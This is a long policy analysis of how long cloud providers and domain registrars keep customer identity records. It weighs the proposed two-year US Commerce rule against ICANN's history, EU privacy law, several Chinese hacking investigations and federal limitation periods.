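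The deadline also creates a gap in the records. If an operator ended a Chinese customer's contract in January 2027 to avoid applying for a license, it could argue that the rental never became part of a controlled transaction. It might then immediately delete the contract, which investigators would want when looking into past remote access.

Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. It also notes that the usual exception for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made system. The firm represents companies that would have to comply, but its request for clarity about the threshold is fair, because operators can't know whose contracts to keep until they know how to count their customers' chips.

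BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". That is a persuasive reason to control large rentals, since a company can train a model on rented chips as easily as on its own, but it doesn't explain why 12,000,000 is the right limit. A Chinese company could also rent just under the limit from each of several unrelated data centers, and each operator might know only about its own share. An identity file at each data center would help investigators connect the accounts, but the 2024 proposal would not require independent foreign operators to keep one.

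### Other rules and bills on cloud customers

BIS had already made customer checks a condition of some chip sales earlier in 2026. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, an exporter seeking a license to sell certain advanced chips to China must show, among other things, that the recipient will use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorized remote access. The requirement applies to particular licensed sales, not to the cloud industry generally. Part 762 requires the exporter to keep its own records about the license and its conditions for five years. The customer files would be in China, where American investigators would have great difficulty getting them.

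The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, after passing an earlier version in September 2024. The bill would let BIS control remote access to sensitive technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, without relying on a chip being moved or put to a different use. It does not list identity details for providers to collect or set a retention period for customer records. BIS would have to set those requirements by regulation, and could choose between the five years it uses for exporters and the two years it proposed for cloud providers.

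## Domain-name registrars and the same two-year period

Registrars, the companies that sell domain names, have already had to keep customers' details for two years after the customers leave. This requirement was in their contract with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system. European privacy authorities objected to it before it took effect. In August 2025 ICANN cut the period to 15 months and shortened the list of data to be kept. BIS left domain registration out of its 2024 proposal, but cloud providers would face much the same European objection.

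### What the 2013 agreement required

ICANN's 2009 contract required registrars to keep registration and payment records for up to three years after a customer deleted a domain name or moved it to another registrar. The 2013 contract, now amended as ICANN's *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2023), shortened this period and divided the records into two groups.

Registrars had to keep names, postal addresses, email addresses and telephone numbers for as long as they managed the domain name (ICANN calls this "sponsorship") and for two years afterwards. The same period applied to any payment card they kept on file for renewals. They had to keep other payment details and session logs, including IP addresses, for only 180 days after the relevant interaction.

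Suppose Maravel registered a domain name on 1 March 2027 and gave it up on 1 March 2030. Under the 2013 terms, the registrar would have to keep Maravel's address until March 2032 but could delete the log of the original sign-up after 28 August 2027. If Maravel had opened and closed a cloud account on the same dates, BIS's proposal would make the provider keep both the address and the log until March 2032. The registrar's shorter period for logs protects privacy, but it could leave investigators with a false name and no IP address to check it against.

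The two-year period also had a clear starting date, because a registrar knows when it stops managing a domain name. ICANN did not have to choose between an account's last access and its closure.

Governments had strongly supported the retention requirements through ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, according to ICANN's *Data Retention Requirements in the 2013 RAA*. But ICANN knew that the requirements might conflict with European law. ICANN's April 2013 draft, *Data Retention Specification* (2013), deleted an exception at the start of the text for anything that local law prohibited. In the final agreement, a registrar with a legal conflict had to request a waiver and support the request with a law firm's opinion, or a ruling or written guidance from a government body.

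### The European objection and the waivers

In January 2014 the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party (2014), which represented the EU's national privacy authorities, wrote to ICANN that the requirement was incompatible with EU law. The 1995 Data Protection Directive allowed companies to keep personally identifiable data only as long as necessary for the purpose of collecting it. ICANN had not specified a legitimate purpose for either the two-year period or the shorter one that was compatible with the reason registrars collected the data. All 28 national authorities confirmed that the letter reflected the law in their countries.

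The Working Party had raised similar concerns while ICANN was still negotiating the agreement, iTnews reported in *Europe slams WHOIS data demands*. The Working Party wanted its letters to count as the written guidance registrars needed for a waiver. ICANN did not accept this, so registrars had to make their own cases.

In April 2014 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, also wrote to ICANN. According to CircleID's *European Data Protection Supervisor Smacks ICANN on Privacy Issues* (2014), the Supervisor cited a new ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that struck down the Data Retention Directive. The directive had made telephone and internet companies keep records of communications for the police.

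By early 2014, registrars in the EU had submitted 15 waiver requests. On 24 January, ICANN announced a preliminary decision to let OVH, a French registrar that also rents out servers, keep certain data for one year after it stopped sponsoring a domain name, instead of two. ICANN negotiated country by country because authorities could interpret the same directive differently, so one European registrar might keep a customer's details twice as long as another.

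ICANN used practical examples to defend keeping some records. If a thief transferred a domain name to another registrar, the old registrar's records could help the owner get it back. A victim of identity theft might dispute a card charge for a domain name that the registrar had already deleted. ICANN's *Description of 2013 RAA Data Retention Specification* (2015) added that people may not notice such a charge for a year or more.

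These are good reasons for keeping some records after a customer leaves, but they don't show that two years is the right period. They also have little to do with policing. In its 2015 list, ICANN named courts and government authorities as possible recipients of the data under a subpoena or order, but did not list criminal investigations among the purposes for keeping it.

### How two years became 15 months

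The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the 1995 directive in May 2018. It kept the directive's limit on how long personal data may be stored and added fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. According to *Second plenary meeting*, the European Data Protection Board, which succeeded the Working Party, soon sent ICANN a letter that covered retention.

Andrea Jelinek, chair of the European Data Protection Board, wrote that ICANN had yet to show why registrars must keep each item for two years, according to MediaPost's *EU Data Chair Weighs In Against ICANN* (2018). She also warned ICANN not to confuse its own purposes with those of third parties. The European board told ICANN to reconsider the period and document why it was necessary, Domain Incite reported.

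The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) develops ICANN's policy for domain names such as .com. In July 2018 it asked a working team what could justify keeping data after a registration ended (GNSO, 2018). The team looked for the purpose that required keeping the data longest, and found that it was ICANN's procedure for disputes over transfers between registrars.

A registrar has 12 months to file a complaint about a transfer. The GNSO's *Final Report of the Temporary Specification for gTLD Registration Data* (2019) adds three months, for a total of 15, so that the data will still exist if a complaint is filed on the last day. It allows another three months for deleting the data, and recommends that registrars be required to keep only the data needed for transfer disputes.

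The team also considered third parties outside ICANN who want the data, such as police and trademark owners. It accepted lawful disclosure to them as a purpose and listed a legal ground for collecting and disclosing data for that purpose, but it entered "N/A" for retention. Police could ask for data that a registrar still had, but the possibility of such requests did not lengthen the retention period.

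ICANN's staff and the industry then disagreed about how to write this into policy. In a working document, the *Rationale Doc*, staff proposed that registrars keep all registration data for 15 months and argued that ICANN could also request it for other lawful purposes. Registrars and registries replied that a company must define its purposes before it processes the data, and that the only purpose ICANN had documented was transfer disputes.

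The industry prevailed on which data registrars must keep under ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026), which took effect on 21 August 2025. Section 12 requires them to keep only the data needed for transfer disputes, for at least 15 months after sponsorship ends or the name passes to a new owner. But under an accompanying note, others may still request the retained data for different purposes. Registrars may keep data longer where they have a legal basis, and may still seek a waiver to keep it for less time.

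| Rules | Names and contact details | Payment details and session logs |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN's 2009 agreement | Up to three years after deletion or transfer | Up to three years for payment records |
| ICANN's 2013 agreement | Two years after sponsorship ends | Generally 180 days after the interaction |
| ICANN's policy since August 2025 | 15 months, if a transfer dispute would need them | Generally 180 days after the interaction |
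| BIS's 2024 proposal for cloud accounts | Two years after closure or last access | Two years after closure or last access |

ICANN also requires registrars to acknowledge a properly made request within two business days and normally respond within 30 days. In May 2026 it added a 24-hour limit for urgent requests, including those about imminent threats to critical infrastructure, but the limit will apply only once ICANN has a system to authenticate the police and other authorities who make such requests. Faster answers make a short retention period less harmful, but they don't help an investigator who discovers an attack after the registrar has deleted the data.

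### What would let a European reseller keep the file

Vouga, the reseller in Porto, would face the same problem with Maravel's file if its contract with Tarn required it to keep the file for two years. The GDPR protects people, so Maravel's company name is not personal data, but Ana Reis's address and passport are. An employee's name in a company's contact details is also personal data, as the board told ICANN in the letter that Domain Incite described.

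A company needs one of six legal grounds to store personal data, because storage counts as processing. One ground is compliance with a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU law or the law of a member state, so an American regulation does not qualify. The same limit applies to the ground for tasks in the public interest, as the registrars pointed out in the ICANN document.

Consent would be unreliable because Reis could withdraw it. Vouga could rely on its contract only if the customer was an individual, and only for data it needed to perform that contract, which would be very little once the account closed.

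The remaining ground is "legitimate interests", which the GNSO team chose for most of ICANN's own retention. Vouga would have to show that it had a genuine interest, that it needed the data to pursue that interest, and that Reis's rights did not outweigh it. Vouga clearly has an interest in keeping its American supplier. It might also need records to answer a complaint about an attack, contest a refund or recognise a customer it had banned.

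Possible future police use would probably not justify keeping the file on its own. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that a private company cannot normally claim a legitimate interest in sharing information with police to fight crime, because this is unrelated to its business. Vouga could reply that its interest is commercial, since it would lose its servers if it deleted the file early. A privacy authority might accept that argument for a name and address, but less readily for thousands of sign-in records about a customer nobody suspects. If it did, any foreign government could get around the limit by making a supplier write its demands into a contract.

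Vouga would therefore have a reasonable case for keeping Maravel's basic details for about a year, when refunds and complaints are most likely, but a weaker case for keeping passport copies and the full log for two years. Tax law often requires European companies to keep invoices for more than two years, so they might keep a customer's name and billing address anyway.

Tarn would have a somewhat stronger case for keeping the file when it sold through its Lisbon branch, because Commerce could fine Tarn directly for deleting it. But the GDPR would still apply to the branch's customers, and Tarn would have to weigh its interest in avoiding an American fine against their interests.

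A European law could solve the problem. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says two of the court's rulings found that compulsory bulk retention of communications data violates fundamental rights. But in 2020 the court allowed national laws that make communications companies keep their users' basic identity details to fight crime, with tighter limits for internet addresses. Portugal might be able to require something similar of cloud resellers, which would give Vouga a legal obligation to rely on.

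### Testing Commerce's assurance

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security gave an assurance about international obligations in reply to comments on privacy law. That assurance may be correct for many files, since the GDPR does not normally apply to an American provider's records on a company in Japan.

BIS's argument is unconvincing for European individuals because BIS did not identify an exemption that would cover their data. The GDPR lets the EU and its member states restrict privacy rights for national security and policing, but only through their own laws. It has no general exemption for companies that follow another country's rules. BIS also referred only to collecting data, whereas the European authorities' complaint to ICANN was about keeping it after the customer had left.

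ICANN offered registrars a waiver, but BIS proposed exemptions only for companies with an approved program for deterring abuse, which a small reseller with a privacy problem may not have. Trump's order allows exemptions more broadly. Under it, the Secretary of Commerce can exempt any provider or any type of account or customer, with good security practice as one possible reason.

Commerce could therefore add a waiver for resellers that prove local law forbids keeping records for the full two years. Intruders might then look for resellers with waivers, so it would be sensible to shorten the period only for particular records, as ICANN proposed for OVH, and keep the rest of the requirement.

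### The risk of theft

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that customers would have to hand over sensitive information in unsecured forms such as scans of paper documents. Hackers might attack cloud providers to steal the scans. ITIF also expected that the intruders BIS wants to identify would use stolen identities, shell companies or verified accounts bought from criminals.

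These two points make a stronger objection together than either does alone. If an intruder signed up with a stolen passport, the provider would keep a copy of an innocent person's document for two years after the account closed. Another thief could steal that copy, so keeping it would mostly endanger the passport's owner.

Commerce has not answered ITIF, but the 2024 proposal already included some safeguards, mainly limits on who may see the records, with encryption optional. BIS also asked whether providers could accept digital identification or use privacy-enhancing technology to verify customers. With a digital identity, a provider might keep only signed confirmation that the check succeeded, which would be much less useful to a thief than a passport scan.

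A simpler safeguard would be for providers to delete the scan after the check and keep only the written description that BIS would accept. BIS would also require them to keep all the information they obtained, so it should confirm that they may delete the scan.

ITIF predicted that the EU would "inevitably act" against the requirement. The registrars' experience suggests that any action could be slow, since 12 years passed between ICANN's adoption of the 2013 agreement and the start of the shorter period. Losing customers may be a greater risk to cloud providers than EU action. ITIF noted that SecNumCloud, a French security certification, already effectively excludes American companies because of concerns about US government access to data. A large store of European passport records, kept partly for American investigators, would give other governments a reason to adopt similar certifications.

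### How far the comparison goes

Registrars hold much simpler data than cloud providers would. Under the current policy, a registrar must collect a customer's name, address, phone number and email address, but does not need a passport or a list of owners. European authorities objected to keeping even this data for two years, so they would have more reason to object to keeping a full identity file for as long.

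Cloud companies would also be in a weaker legal position than registrars. ICANN's requirement was a term in a private contract, and ICANN acknowledged that national law took precedence over it. The BIS requirement would be a federal regulation with penalties, and American courts do not automatically excuse a company because a foreign law forbids what the regulation requires. A US provider with European customers could have to break one law to comply with the other.

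Commerce's stated aim, however, is to help investigators. ICANN coordinates domain names and could not easily give police work as its own reason for keeping data. This difference doesn't give Vouga a legal ground in Portugal, but it does mean Commerce should not simply copy the 15 months, which ICANN derived from a deadline for domain-name disputes.

Commerce could instead copy the method and work out how long investigators need each kind of record. No filing deadline limits when a victim discovers an intrusion, so the department would have to start with how late investigators have needed a customer's name in past cases.

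## Intrusion cases: how late investigators needed a customer's name

Prosecutors almost never publish the date an investigator first asked a hosting company who had rented a server, which would be the most useful date here. They publish when the intruders used the servers and when a grand jury returned charges, and the request usually falls between the two. In the cases below, those two dates are between just under three months and more than three and a half years apart.

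### Four sets of rented servers

In 2017, intruders stole personal data on about 145 million Americans from Equifax, a credit reporting agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of 28 January 2020, *United States of America v. Wu Zhiyong*, accused four members of the Chinese military of the theft. Prosecutors alleged that the group worked through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries, obtained those outside China from resellers, and set at least one leased server to erase its logs every day.

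The other three sets of servers involve two Chinese citizens, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2023 indictment, *United States of America v. Yin Kecheng*, accuses them of breaking into American companies and public bodies between June 2018 and November 2020 and selling what they stole. They allegedly used servers from two foreign hosting companies.

In an affidavit published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2025), an FBI agent attributed the 2024 intrusion into the US Treasury to Yin and traced some of the servers involved to an account at an unnamed hosting company. The agent also asked a court to seize an account that Zhou allegedly controlled at Vultr, a cloud company in Florida.

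The charges against Yin and Zhou are allegations. Both were at large in China when the charges became public, according to The Record's *US charges Chinese nationals in cyberattacks on Treasury, dissidents and more*.

| Step | Equifax | Yin and Zhou, 2018 to 2020 | Treasury | Zhou's Vultr account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of rental | Unknown | 28 June 2018 at one company, 3 June 2019 at the other | 29 September 2024 | 26 July 2017 |
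| Last known use | 30 July 2017 | 8 July 2020 and 1 August 2019 | About 6 December 2024 | Still active on 27 January 2025 |
| Date abandoned | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not abandoned |
| Intrusion found | By September 2017 | Unknown | By 8 December 2024 | Unknown |
| Servers traced to a customer | Unknown | Unknown | By 4 March 2025 | By 27 January 2025 |
| Charges or public attribution | 28 January 2020 | 2023, public on 5 March 2025 | January 2025 | 5 March 2025 |

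Equifax discovered its breach before disclosing it in September 2017, according to TechTarget. The March 2025 date is when the government announced the charges against Yin and Zhou, along with new sanctions (Fortune, 2025). In the Treasury case, the January date refers to sanctions on Yin. The 2023 indictment predates the Treasury intrusion and doesn't cover it.

The Treasury dates are also incomplete. The intrusion began around 2 September 2024, almost four weeks before anyone opened the account in the table, so the intruders must have used other servers first.

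The espionage intrusion at SolarWinds, a software company, does not fit in the table. When Trump signed his order in January 2021, the White House said abuse of rented American infrastructure had played a role in that intrusion and in "every cyber incident during the last four years", but it gave no dates for any server. The claim about every incident is too broad to believe.

### Whether the file would have survived

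None of these documents gives the date of an intruder's last sign-in. The table below therefore counts from the last known use and shows whether a provider that deleted its file as soon as the retention period allowed would still have had it. If the intruders returned later, the provider would have kept the file longer.

| Event | Time since last known use | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
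| Equifax discloses the breach | One to two months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equifax indictment | About 2 years 6 months | No | No | Yes |
| Yin and Zhou indictment, servers last used in July 2020 | At least 2 years 8 months | No | No | Yes |
| Yin and Zhou indictment, servers last used in August 2019 | At least 3 years 7 months | No | No | Yes |
| That indictment becomes public, July 2020 servers | Almost 4 years 8 months | No | No | Yes |
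| That indictment becomes public, August 2019 servers | 5 years 7 months | No | No | No |
| Treasury learns of its intrusion | 2 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FBI affidavit on the Treasury intrusion | 88 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FBI affidavit on the Vultr account | Account still open | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Prosecutors need evidence well before they go to a grand jury, so they already have their copies of the files by the time an indictment becomes public. The two rows about March 2025 therefore matter least in judging whether two years is too short, even though the files in both older cases would have been gone before the indictment.

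In the Equifax case, a customer file kept for two years would have expired on 30 July 2019. MIT Technology Review described the indictment as the result of a two-year investigation, so the investigation probably began around the start of 2018. Investigators would then have had about 18 months to reach the right reseller before the file expired, or about six months with a one-year retention period.

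Six months is very little time to work through resellers in nearly 20 countries. In *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Department of Justice credited its international office with critical help in obtaining evidence from overseas, but did not say how long that took or whether the evidence included any reseller's customer records.

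The 2018 to 2020 case is harder to interpret because the indictment doesn't show when agents traced the servers. The FBI already knew about Yin, because a grand jury had secretly indicted him in 2018 over intrusions between 2013 and 2015. Agents may have traced the later servers while he was still using them, and then even a short retention period would have been enough. Or they may have found the servers in 2022, when a file kept for two years on the servers last used in August 2019 would have been gone.

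The Treasury investigation moved much faster. The FBI agent swore the affidavit 86 days after the department learned of the intrusion. BSA's proposed 90-day limit, counted from the last known use, would have expired on 6 March 2025, two days after the affidavit.

The FBI may have been so quick because it was already following Yin's accounts. The agent had examined a copy of one of his servers as it stood on 10 September 2024, three months before the Treasury learned of the intrusion. An investigation that began without a suspect would probably have taken longer.

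### Why older accounts matter

The Treasury case is also the best evidence here for choosing two years over one. The FBI connected the September 2024 account to two earlier accounts at the same company, which Yin allegedly opened in May 2021 and August 2023. All three accounts shared a source of funds, and tracing the money eventually led to an account in Yin's name.

The last activity on the 2021 account in the affidavit is dated 5 August 2023. If the intruder then stopped using the account, a customer file kept for one year after that date would have expired on 5 August 2024, about four weeks before the Treasury intrusion began. A file kept for two years would have lasted until August 2025. The FBI could still have used the 2023 account, so losing the oldest file might not have ruined the case. But investigators often find a connection only when they can compare older evidence with a later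 attack.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security justified its proposal partly by saying that intruders register for services and replace them quickly. But the FBI agent wrote that people like Yin and Zhou keep accounts for a long time if they think nobody is watching, because buying new ones costs money and risks exposing them.

Both descriptions can be correct, because intruders may change servers quickly within a single account. Between 24 May and 5 August 2023, someone used the 2021 account to set up about 28 new servers. The Vultr account had been open for seven and a half years when the FBI checked it in January 2025. Zhou was still using it, so Commerce's proposed two-year retention period would not have begun.

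A long-lived account helps investigators only if they can trace a server to it. The FBI started with the internet address used to create a Skype account in October 2018. The address belonged to Vultr, whose records showed which customer had controlled it. BIS's list for the identity file does not include these address assignment records. Without them, the rest of Zhou's file would have been very hard to find.

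### Which providers the proposal would have covered

Vultr is the only hosting company in these cases that is clearly a US provider. The servers in the 2018 to 2020 case came from foreign companies. In the Equifax case, prosecutors did not name the resellers, and the individual servers they described were in places such as Taiwan, Switzerland and Singapore.

Commerce's proposal would have covered a foreign company only if it resold an American provider's service, as some of these companies may have done. If a company did not, no American retention period would have preserved its records, and investigators would have depended on whatever it chose to keep. The cases are therefore better evidence of when investigators need records than of how often the proposed rule would have supplied them.

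### How long intruders stay undetected

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates intrusions, publishes yearly figures on "dwell time", the time an intruder is inside a network before someone notices. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Koreans who take remote technology jobs on their government's behalf.

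Some intrusions last far longer. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives intruders continued access, lasted 393 days on average, though a few very long cases may have raised that mean.

Some intrusions can last for years even when the median is two weeks, because the median depends only on the middle of the list. Suppose a company investigates nine intrusions that went unnoticed for 3, 5, 7, 10, 14, 120, 200, 400 and 1,000 days. The median is 14 days, and it would still be 14 if the longest had lasted ten years.

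Criminals and spies also have different incentives to hide. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, while a spy gains most by staying unnoticed. Mandiant found that the attackers informed the victim in 44 percent of ransomware cases. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes the two groups as diverging, with criminals seeking immediate effect and spies seeking long-term access.

Dwell time and the retention period start on different dates. If an intruder uses one server until the victim notices, the account's last access may be the day of discovery, even after a year inside the network. The danger is greater when an intruder changes accounts along the way. Suppose the intruder breaks in from one rented server, abandons that account the same day and continues from another. The number of days left before the provider could delete the first file would be:

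| Time before discovery | 90-day period | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (median, all cases) | 76 | 351 | 716 | 1,811 |
| 122 days (median, espionage) | Expired | 243 | 608 | 1,703 |
| 393 days (average, BRICKSTORM) | Expired | Expired | 337 | 1,432 |

In the last row, a two-year retention period would leave investigators about 11 months to find the server's address, identify the provider and serve a legal demand. An eight-month request through a foreign government, like the one to the Portuguese reseller Vouga described earlier, would use up most of that time.

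The victim's own logs may disappear first. Many organisations delete them after 90 days, and Kutscher warns that after an intrusion of nearly 400 days they cannot tell how the intruder got in. Without the address of the first connection, investigators don't know which provider to ask, so a five-year identity file would not help them. The accounts the intruder used more recently might still be easy to trace.

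### Why well-known cases are a poor guide

Prosecutors bring charges when they have identified someone, so if an investigation failed because a hosting company had deleted the only useful record, there would probably be no indictment. Court records can therefore make short retention periods look less harmful than they are.

Other features of these cases have the opposite effect. A theft from the Treasury or from 145 million people justifies years of work, and prosecutors may keep an indictment secret while they hope for an arrest. Police put far less effort into most ordinary crimes, so they are likely to ask for a customer's name early or not at all.

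The sample is also tiny. Three of the four sets of servers involve the same two men, and all four involve people whom prosecutors connect to China. Their habits may be a poor guide to those of a fraudster in another country who rents one server for a weekend.

Mandiant's sample is much larger but also biased, because it includes only intrusions that someone discovered and Mandiant investigated. An intrusion that began in 2024 and is still undetected is not in the figures, so the true times are probably longer, especially for espionage.

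Arrests can come much later than the charges. Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen, is accused of intrusions between February 2020 and June 2021, including some in the worldwide HAFNIUM campaign. Italian police arrested him on 3 July 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Arrest of Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker*. He appeared in court in Houston in April 2026, according to the department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*.

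By the time of an arrest like Xu's, prosecutors should have copies of the records behind their charges. But a suspect's phone or testimony could reveal accounts the prosecutors didn't know about. If Xu had abandoned such an account in June 2021, a two-year file would have expired two years before his arrest. A five-year file would still have had about two months left when he appeared in court. This supports a longer period, but only for cases that lead to an arrest, and most suspects of this kind avoid arrest.

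### False names and real payment cards

Commenters told Commerce in 2021 that capable intruders would get past identity checks, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation later predicted that they would use stolen identities and shell companies. As they expected, the customer names were false. Zhou's Vultr account was under the name "Charles Long", and an account that Yin allegedly used to register domain names was under "Fork Latin".

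The payments were much more revealing. The affidavit lists 12 cards that paid for the Vultr account between July 2017 and September 2023. Ten were in Zhou Shuai's name, and one was in the name of a woman he had listed as his wife on US visa applications. Many payments were also linked to an email address that the FBI had already connected to him. The agent said that sophisticated intruders commonly use aliases but that financial transactions are harder to make anonymous.

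Investigators could also trace payments made in bitcoin. The 2023 indictment lists 15 bitcoin payments for servers between June and October 2019, worth about $466 in total. According to prosecutors, money for the group's servers came from an account that a former member of the Chinese military owned or controlled. Bitcoin's public ledger keeps transactions permanently, but investigators may need the hosting company's records to learn which customer a payment was for.

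Sign-in records provided another link. On 29 September 2024, the last internet address used to sign in to the 2023 account was also used to create the new account. The FBI had earlier found a similar pattern between October 2021 and February 2022, when someone used the same addresses for Yin's personal online account and for a cloud account involved in intrusions, sometimes only two or three minutes apart.

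Matches like these require a full log with exact times. The narrower reading of BIS's text would allow a log of only about four sign-ins a year, which would almost certainly have missed both.

"Fork Latin" left a trail of this kind at Namecheap, an American domain-name registrar. The account listed a French telephone number and a street address in Antony, but the FBI found that the address was in another town, Aix-les-Bains. A simple check might have caught the discrepancy. More importantly, someone had created the account and registered the first two domain names from a server that belonged to Yin's 2023 hosting account.

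ICANN's rules generally require registrars to keep such session logs for 180 days. For the registrations on 18 July and 1 August 2024, that minimum had passed by the end of January 2025, more than a month before the affidavit. The FBI still got the information, either because it asked in time or because Namecheap kept the log longer. A registrar that kept records only for the minimum periods could have deleted the log, the most useful clue in this case, while it still held the false name.

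An ordinary criminal case also provides some evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that an Armenian man named Minasyan registered two virtual servers for RedLine, a program that steals passwords and other data. He also allegedly registered a cryptocurrency account in November 2021 to collect payments from RedLine's users. Prosecutors evidently connected these registrations to him, but the charge alone doesn't show whether he gave his real name.

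These examples support the reply to the false-identity objection, but the intruders rented their servers when no American rule required an identity check, and they might have acted differently under one. If Vultr had asked "Charles Long" for a passport, Zhou might have bought a stolen one and been more careful about his cards. He might also have gone elsewhere or decided that a new account wasn't worth the risk.

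Vultr also kept more than six years of payment history without any such rule. For a provider like that, the proposal might give investigators little useful information beyond verified ownership details, which a skilled intruder would try to falsify. The proposal would help mainly with providers that now delete payment and sign-in records quickly, and the cases don't show how common such providers are.

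### Hijacked connections and uncooperative hosts

Sign-in logs can also point to innocent people. "Fork Latin" registered the last two domain names through internet addresses in Germany and Spain. The FBI agent believed those addresses belonged to victims whose devices Yin had taken over.

Criminals can also rent this kind of disguise. In *United States v. Wang*, U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors described device owners who did not know strangers were using their connections to commit crimes. A provider could accurately record the address of such a connection and keep it for five years without getting any closer to identifying the customer. The address is most useful when combined with other records, as in the Namecheap case, where the earlier entries led back to Yin's server.

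Other intruders choose a host that refuses to cooperate. In July 2026, a US court unsealed charges against three Russians and two hosting companies, Media Land and ML.Cloud. Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks* put the losses from the attacks at more than $62 million, with banks and hospitals among the targets. Prosecutors had first brought the charges in 2024. They say the companies deliberately shielded customers from police demands, according to the Ukrainian news report *США звинувачують російських «куленепробивних» веб-хостерів у кібератаках* (Сизов, 2026).

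This is the hardest part of the objection to answer, because a company that sells protection from the police would ignore a two-year retention rule. Stricter checks in the United States could send more intruders to such hosts. But those hosts are less convenient for an attacker who wants to look like an ordinary customer. The US Treasury had already sanctioned both companies, and a bank can block connections from a sanctioned Russian host far more easily than everything from Vultr.

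## Legal deadlines and the age of records police request

Prosecutors normally have five years to bring charges for a federal crime, but under the 2024 proposal a cloud provider could delete a customer's identity file after two years. Police can prevent this by asking the provider to preserve the file before it is deleted.

### Preservation requests

Getting a subpoena or court order for a customer's records takes time. Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), part of the Stored Communications Act, a government agency can ask a provider to preserve records in the meantime, without a judge's approval. The provider must then take all necessary steps to keep the records it has. This duty lasts 90 days, and the agency can renew the request for another 90.

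Suppose an intruder rents a server from Tarn, the invented US provider, uses it to attack a hospital and closes the account on 1 March 2027. Tarn deletes identity files as soon as the proposed two-year retention period ends, so it will delete the intruder's file just after 1 March 2029.

If an FBI agent sends a preservation request on 1 February 2029, 23 months after the account closed, Tarn must keep the file until 2 May, or until 31 July if the agent renews the request. That gives the agent up to five extra months to get a subpoena. If the request arrives on 1 April 2029, in the 25th month after closure, Tarn has nothing left to preserve, unless it is behind with its deletions and still has the file. The law doesn't require it to recreate a deleted file.

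The agent doesn't need the customer's name, because a request can give the internet address a server had at a given time, as long as Tarn still has the records linking that address to a customer.

Requests sent much earlier would do little to preserve the identity file. A request sent in month 12 and renewed once would expire in month 18, when the proposal would still require Tarn to keep the file. The request could preserve the address assignments and the server's contents, which the proposal would not require Tarn to keep.

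The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, objects that investigators use preservation requests to make providers copy tens or hundreds of thousands of private accounts in case they need them later. It adds that when a warrant follows, it often comes well after the first 90 days. The objection is weaker for identity files, which are less intimate than private messages and other stored content. Providers would already be storing identity files under BIS's proposal, so a preservation request would only postpone their deletion.

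### The deadline for charging an intruder

Under 18 U.S.C. 3282, prosecutors generally have five years from the offence to bring federal charges, and this limit covers most computer intrusions. Some crimes have longer limits, such as ten years for wire fraud that affects a bank. A court can also suspend the limit for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from abroad.

For the attack on the hospital, the deadlines would fall as follows, assuming the intruder committed the last offence on the day the account closed:

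| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Tarn may delete the identity file | After 1 March 2029 |
| Normal deadline for charging the intruder | About 1 March 2032 |
| Deadline with the longest suspension for foreign evidence | About 1 March 2035 |
| Deadline for a penalty case against Tarn over a violation that ended on 1 March 2027 | About 1 March 2037 |

Prosecutors would therefore have at least three years in which they could still charge the intruder but might no longer be able to get the file. There would be no gap if the intruder had kept using the account until March 2030, because Tarn would then have had to keep the file until March 2032, when the normal time limit for the 2027 attack runs out.

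The limitation period doesn't prove that providers should keep files for five years. It protects people from stale charges and sets the latest date for an indictment, whereas investigators need a customer's name much earlier, while they are still working out whom to charge. In the Equifax case, described in the previous section, about two and a half years passed between the last known use of a server and the indictment. Keeping files for five years would cover nearly any investigation that could still end in charges, but most of the files would belong to customers nobody ever investigates.

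### The deadline for penalising the provider

BIS based its proposal on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so a provider that broke the rule would face that act's penalties. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1705, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary of the proposal, *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*, warned clients about the prison terms.

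A law enacted on 24 April 2024 extended the time limit for such cases from five years to ten. The government must now bring an indictment or begin a civil penalty case within ten years of the latest date of the violation. Issuing a formal pre-penalty notice is enough to begin a civil case. National Law Review's *So Out of Luck!* notes that the change affects Commerce Department programs under the act as well as Treasury sanctions. The change does not extend the limit for export controls, as *The Legality of Retroactively Enforcing Limitations Periods Extensions* (2025) notes, so it does not apply to the November 2026 data center rule.

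BIS published its proposal three months before the time limit for penalties changed, and the comment period ended five days after the change. The proposed two-year retention period was three years shorter than the time limit when BIS chose it, and is now eight years shorter.

Suppose Commerce accused Tarn in 2035 of accepting an obviously forged passport from the hospital's attacker. Tarn might have checked the passport carefully, but it could have lawfully deleted the copy, its notes and the test payment result in 2029. Commerce would have to prove the violation, and the missing file would make that harder. But Commerce might have other evidence, such as a copy the FBI obtained in 2028, and Tarn would have little to rebut it with.

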